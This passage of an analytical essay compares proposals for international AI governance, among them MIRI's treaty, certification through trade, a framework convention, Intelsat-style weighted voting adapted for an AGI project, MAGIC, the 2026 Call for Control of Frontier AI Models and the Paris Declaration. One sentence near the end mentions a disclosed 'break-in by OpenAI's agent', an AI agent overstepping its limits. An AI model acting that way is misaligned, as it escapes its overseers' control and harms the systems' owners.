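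The United States and China would join such a treaty only if both thought winning the race was about as dangerous as losing it. MIRI's paper argues that AI could surpass people at every mental task within a few years, though it admits the date is hard to predict. A government that believes this has good reason to stop if its rival stops too, but one that doubts it, as the Trump administration plainly does, would think it was giving up a leading industry for nothing.

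The plan relies mainly on controlling the supply of chips to deal with states that stay out. That should work against most countries, but the United States designs the best chips and China makes its own. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It compares the creation of superintelligence by one non-member to a mass nuclear exchange, and says that it "must be treated accordingly". Taken literally, this would mean threatening force against a country that had attacked nobody, which the Charter forbids. A threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country would also be hard to believe.

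### Certifying countries

Inspectors looking for violations can also learn secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to discover other countries' technology. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries, but leave the licensing and inspection of companies to each country's own regulator. The organisation would audit the regulator, checking whether national law met the standards and whether the regulator could enforce it. A country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

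Certified countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell it advanced chips. In the stricter version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments often leave it to one another to punish a violator, but here the punishment would be automatic unless they acted together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues concede that if one big market left, others might follow until the scheme collapsed.

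Their model is civil aviation, where both the United States and China already accept this kind of rule. The US aviation authority can ban a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls below international standards. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards. Trager and colleagues also cite a study finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects.

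AI differs from aviation in who depends on whom. When the United States cut off two models in June 2026, its allies lost a service. If they banned American AI because Washington had refused certification, they would impose the same loss on themselves. Supporters could reply that Apple, Google and Microsoft adopted European privacy rules to keep access to the European market. But those companies could comply without their government's help, whereas an AI company could not get certified if its government refused. The organisation could certify willing companies directly, but it would then need inspectors in the laboratories after all.

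The import ban would also be hard to apply. MIRI's paper noted in 2025 that some big technology companies already claimed AI wrote much of their code, so customs officials would have to trace AI through most modern software. A ban limited to AI services and the models behind them would be more practical. The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence agencies, so a government could avoid the rules by taking over a company's most dangerous project.

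Countries that might form the first group are not ready either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all twenty regulate the same four functions and draw on the same few international documents, but differ in almost everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen define it by a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea define it by a property of the model and add a numerical trigger. The same model could therefore need a licence in one certified country and fall outside the rules in another. The countries would first have to agree on a definition, and Trager and colleagues do say that certification should wait for consensus on minimum standards.

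The proposal leaves the voting rules to the founders. The board would include countries with frontier AI, countries without it, and experts from outside government. To keep powerful states in, the founders could weight votes by the size of each economy, grant permanent seats, or require decisions by consensus, which in practice tends to favour stronger states.

### A framework convention

The Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) proposes a broader and looser treaty in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. The treaty would aim to share AI's benefits, deal with its global risks, and make decisions about AI that people regard as legitimate. A framework convention usually states goals and sets up regular meetings. Its members add binding rules later in separate protocols, which each state may accept or refuse.

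This kind of treaty is the easiest for the United States and China to join because it commits them to so little. Both joined the climate convention of 1992, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding limits on emissions. The ozone treaties are a more hopeful precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on any chemical, but governments agreed to limits in the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later, after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer. An AI convention could have rules ready to adopt if a comparable shock changed governments' minds. Even two and a half years would be slow for AI, though, and without a shock the convention might do little more than the UN's Global Dialogue does now.

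### How Intelsat counted votes

All these designs start by treating states as equals, at least formally. Forethought would rather copy Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites and gave its members votes in proportion to their investment.

The United States could have built the network alone. By 1964 it had a large technical lead, and COMSAT, a private company that Congress created for the purpose, had already ordered the first satellite. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose partners anyway because it wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, and needed other governments' consent for ground stations and radio frequencies. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries.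 American officials kept the negotiations out of the UN, where they expected Soviet delays and a demand for one vote per country.

The talks took two years. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61.0% of the votes, the United Kingdom 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought's figure of 60.1% for the United States seems to be a slip.) These shares also set what each member paid and owned. Forethought reports that negotiators based them on estimates of international telephone traffic.

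The governing committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If that failed, a majority of votes decided ordinary questions, so the United States, with 61.0 percent, could win alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as budgets and major contracts, needed supporters whose votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 points, which meant 73.5 percent. The other members had 39.0 percent between them and could pass nothing without the United States.

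The numbers were chosen so that the United States could not reach 12.5 extra points without some European support, since Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%. But if the committee had not agreed after sixty days, the requirement for certain decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 points. If Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States, the Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

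As new countries joined, the existing members' shares shrank in proportion. The treaty limited newcomers to a combined 17%, so the American share could never fall below 61.0% × 0.83, or about 50.6%.

In return for accepting these terms, the Europeans got a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. It also partly restored sovereign equality. The text published in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981) gave each member state one vote in an Assembly, which decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. A Board of Governors, with seats based mainly on investment, ran the business. Small investors could combine their shares to earn a seat, and a few seats went to regional groups of at least five members regardless of their investment.

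### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this structure to building artificial general intelligence. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other governments and to companies. Shares held by companies would not carry votes.

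Members would stop training their own frontier models, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work. The draft treaty requires approval and oversight for any outside training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country could switch them off. If the technology allowed it, the project would also split the encrypted weights among the founders, so that unlocking a model would require two-thirds of them to agree.

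A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably stayed below the limit and didn't attack members. It could buy access to the models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Outside countries not in good standing would lose all trade connected with AI.

With 52% of the shares, the United States would decide most things by itself. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders would have 15 in total, so if even one of them refused, the United States would have to look for support elsewhere. But company shares carry no votes. If fewer than 78% of all shares carried votes, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes and could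 make major decisions alone too.

Forethought's main proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to major decisions, but its draft treaty leaves that rule out. Intelsat's formula was safer because it required a fixed number of votes on top of the American share, whatever that share was.

Washington would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Forethought thinks US allies could also apply pressure. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that chipmakers need, and a group of countries could threaten to start a rival project. The allies have more to bargain with than the Europeans had in 1964, when they considered building their own satellites and found they lacked the technology.

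But the United States can get much of this without giving anyone else a vote. At their June 2026 summit, which began three days after Washington's directive on Anthropic's models, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American AI (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). The United States would give up much less by offering access than by sharing power, and it could later withdraw that access. Forethought answers that governments might behave very differently once they believed AGI was close, and that a detailed plan should exist by then. That is a sensible reason to work out the plan, but it gives allied governments little to rely on now.

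China would have even less reason to join. Forethought would invite it to buy shares but not to be a founder, because the United States would probably refuse. If China bought the whole 23%, it would still fall short of the third of the votes needed to block a major decision, and it would have no switch to turn off the data centres. It would have to give up its own frontier models in exchange for a share of the profits and a promise from its main rival. If it refused, the trade ban would give it another reason to build its own chips and steal what it could. Forethought accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. The Soviet Union founded its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed small and did Intelsat no harm, but a second AI project could be dangerous even if no other country joined it.

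The promise to renegotiate might also be worth less this time. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could wait for better terms. A project that built AGI first might extend its lead, and its largest member would then have no need to give up votes. One participant in the later Intelsat talks told the COMSAT History Project that the organisation had been "very much a creature of the United States" for six years, and AI could change a lot in that time.

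### A convention when AI reaches a threshold

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also includes a plan that would postpone most decisions. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, and a panel of experts would use technical benchmarks to decide whether AI had reached it. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and hold a convention to draft treaties on AI and the problems it was about to cause, from new weapons to the ownership of resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, but the United States would probably still make the final decisions.

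A country that is more than a month ahead loses little by pausing for a month. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that AI can handle grows by about 21% a month. Pausing might also make rivals less likely to steal models or attack data centres, because they would have a chance to influence the result peacefully. This is also the only one of the proposals that a single government could begin alone.

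Yet a month is very little time to write treaties. The San Francisco conference took two months, even though it started from a draft. Forethought expects governments to do much of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions, but they may not do that work for an event that many of them doubt will happen.

If China took part, it would have to prove that it had stopped training, and no existing system could verify this across a whole country. If it stayed out, it would gain a month on the United States, and an American president who feared losing the lead might refuse to pause. The plan would work best if the two governments had already agreed how to monitor each other's largest data centres, but that is one of the hardest problems the convention is supposed to solve.

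### One project, or several countries together

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, departs further from both models. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023, and *New AI safety treaty paper out* lists it among other plans for an AI treaty. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such projects and share the benefits of MAGIC's work. States would keep their independence in everything else, but they would lose the right to build advanced AI themselves.

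A single project would end the race if every capable country joined, and researchers could then take as long as they needed to make AI safe. But the United States and China would both have to close their companies' frontier programmes and trust a laboratory that neither controlled. They might do that after a disaster, or if both became convinced that they could not control what they were building. If either stayed out, MAGIC would become one more competitor, and its members would have given up the right to develop frontier AI outside it. MAGIC would also concentrate so much power that Bostrom's warning about putting all the eggs in one basket would apply.

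Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", pool their computing power, energy, researchers and data to build competitive AI models together. It argues that such a country must otherwise either depend on foreign frontier AI, which its suppliers may withhold, or limit its use of AI and perhaps fall behind permanently.

The group would begin far behind the United States in computing power, and another frontier developer would add to the race. But the group could offer to stop development in return for a real say in an American project, which is the sort of pressure Forethought has in mind. The group would need to get close enough to the frontier for Washington to take the offer seriously.

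### Rewriting the Charter

The most complete change would be to revise the UN Charter at a conference under Article 109. The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had already published a full redraft in 1958. It gave larger countries more votes in the General Assembly, abolished the veto, and created UN inspectors and a police force to carry out disarmament. In September 2024 President Lula said that Brazil was considering a proposal for a review conference. A new Charter could give AI inspectors a right of entry and let a large majority of states overrule a single objector.

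But each permanent member can reject the results of such a conference, so a limit on the veto would need the consent of all five. Reformers can reply that the founders of the UN wrote a new treaty instead of amending the League's Covenant, and the League closed the following year. Countries that are tired of the veto could write a new treaty too, and invite the permanent members to join later.

That would remove the legal obstacle but not the practical one. If the United States and China stayed in the old organisation, the new one would have no authority over the leading developers, whatever majority it required to pass AI rules. The League, which the United States never joined, had much the same problem. A general revision would also reopen the ban on aggression and everything else in the Charter at a bad moment, leaving negotiators with less attention for AI.

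### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments have adopted none of these designs, but parts of them began to appear in official texts in the second half of 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI if its risks outpaced human oversight. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, saw this as a shift from voluntary promises towards formal rules.

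Norway and Finland led the next step, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It appeared on 21 September with the names of leaders from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries the next day, and the text remains open to others.

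The Call asks companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. Its most ambitious request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The proposal combines the atomic agency's standards and checks with Forethought's idea of a meeting triggered by AI progress.

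The wording is cautious, since an institution that "enables" verification might only publish methods for others to use. The Call doesn't specify who would set the thresholds, how members would vote, or what would happen to a country that ignored the rules. That vagueness probably helped Kazakhstan, Spain and Bahrain agree to the same text. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written for the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such appeals but said the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

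None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was on the 21 September list of signatories. The signatories could still found an institution without them to train evaluators, collect incident reports and agree on definitions that a later treaty would need. That work could help explain why Australia signed, since its prime minister disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agent two days later. The institution could not inspect an American or Chinese laboratory unless the company and its government agreed.

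### Companies as signatories in Paris

Seven weeks later, some of the companies signed a declaration themselves. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

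Developers and governments promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep the ability to shut a model down even during training or internal use. Governments promised to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they set no rule for it.

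Many of the Declaration's promises contain loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The Declaration has no body to check whether anyone keeps these promises.

In both the Westphalian and the Charter models, states make international commitments and then impose them on their companies. The Paris Declaration leaves this rule legally intact, because it isn't a treaty and a company's signature could not have made it one. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that an agreement between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was only a contract, even though the company's home government had helped bring it about. Politically, the Declaration does depart from the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a list of duties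 alongside nine foreign governments, while their own government did not join. If either company breaks a promise, any of the nine can now ask it directly why. The treaties of 1648 offer an odd parallel, since princes and cities that were not fully sovereign signed them along with kings.

The obvious objection is that these companies do not fully control what they have promised. They agreed to follow safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", which for OpenAI and Anthropic means mainly the United States. Washington could also stop them from showing a model to British or Japanese evaluators, as its June directive apparently did with the UK's AI Security Institute. Signing alongside governments may help the companies present themselves as equals in writing the rules meant to restrain them. Supporters could answer that the companies hold the information everyone else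 lacks, and that a weak promise from them is more useful than a strong one from a government with no frontier developer. This is fair for incident reports, which a company can usually decide to send on its own. It is much less convincing for limits on development, because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to competitors that had not signed.

Intelsat included companies in a more orderly way. Governments signed the main treaty, and each could then sign a second, operating agreement or name a public or private body to sign it. COMSAT signed for the United States and the company Kokusai Denshin Denwa for Japan, while France signed as a government. The companies had their own shares, votes and financial duties, and the members planned an arbitration tribunal to settle legal disputes between them. An AI treaty could use the same two levels, with governments agreeing on limits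 and developers signing the detailed terms on testing and access. But a company could join Intelsat only through its government, and it had to leave if its government withdrew from the treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic could sign a similar agreement only if the United States had joined first.
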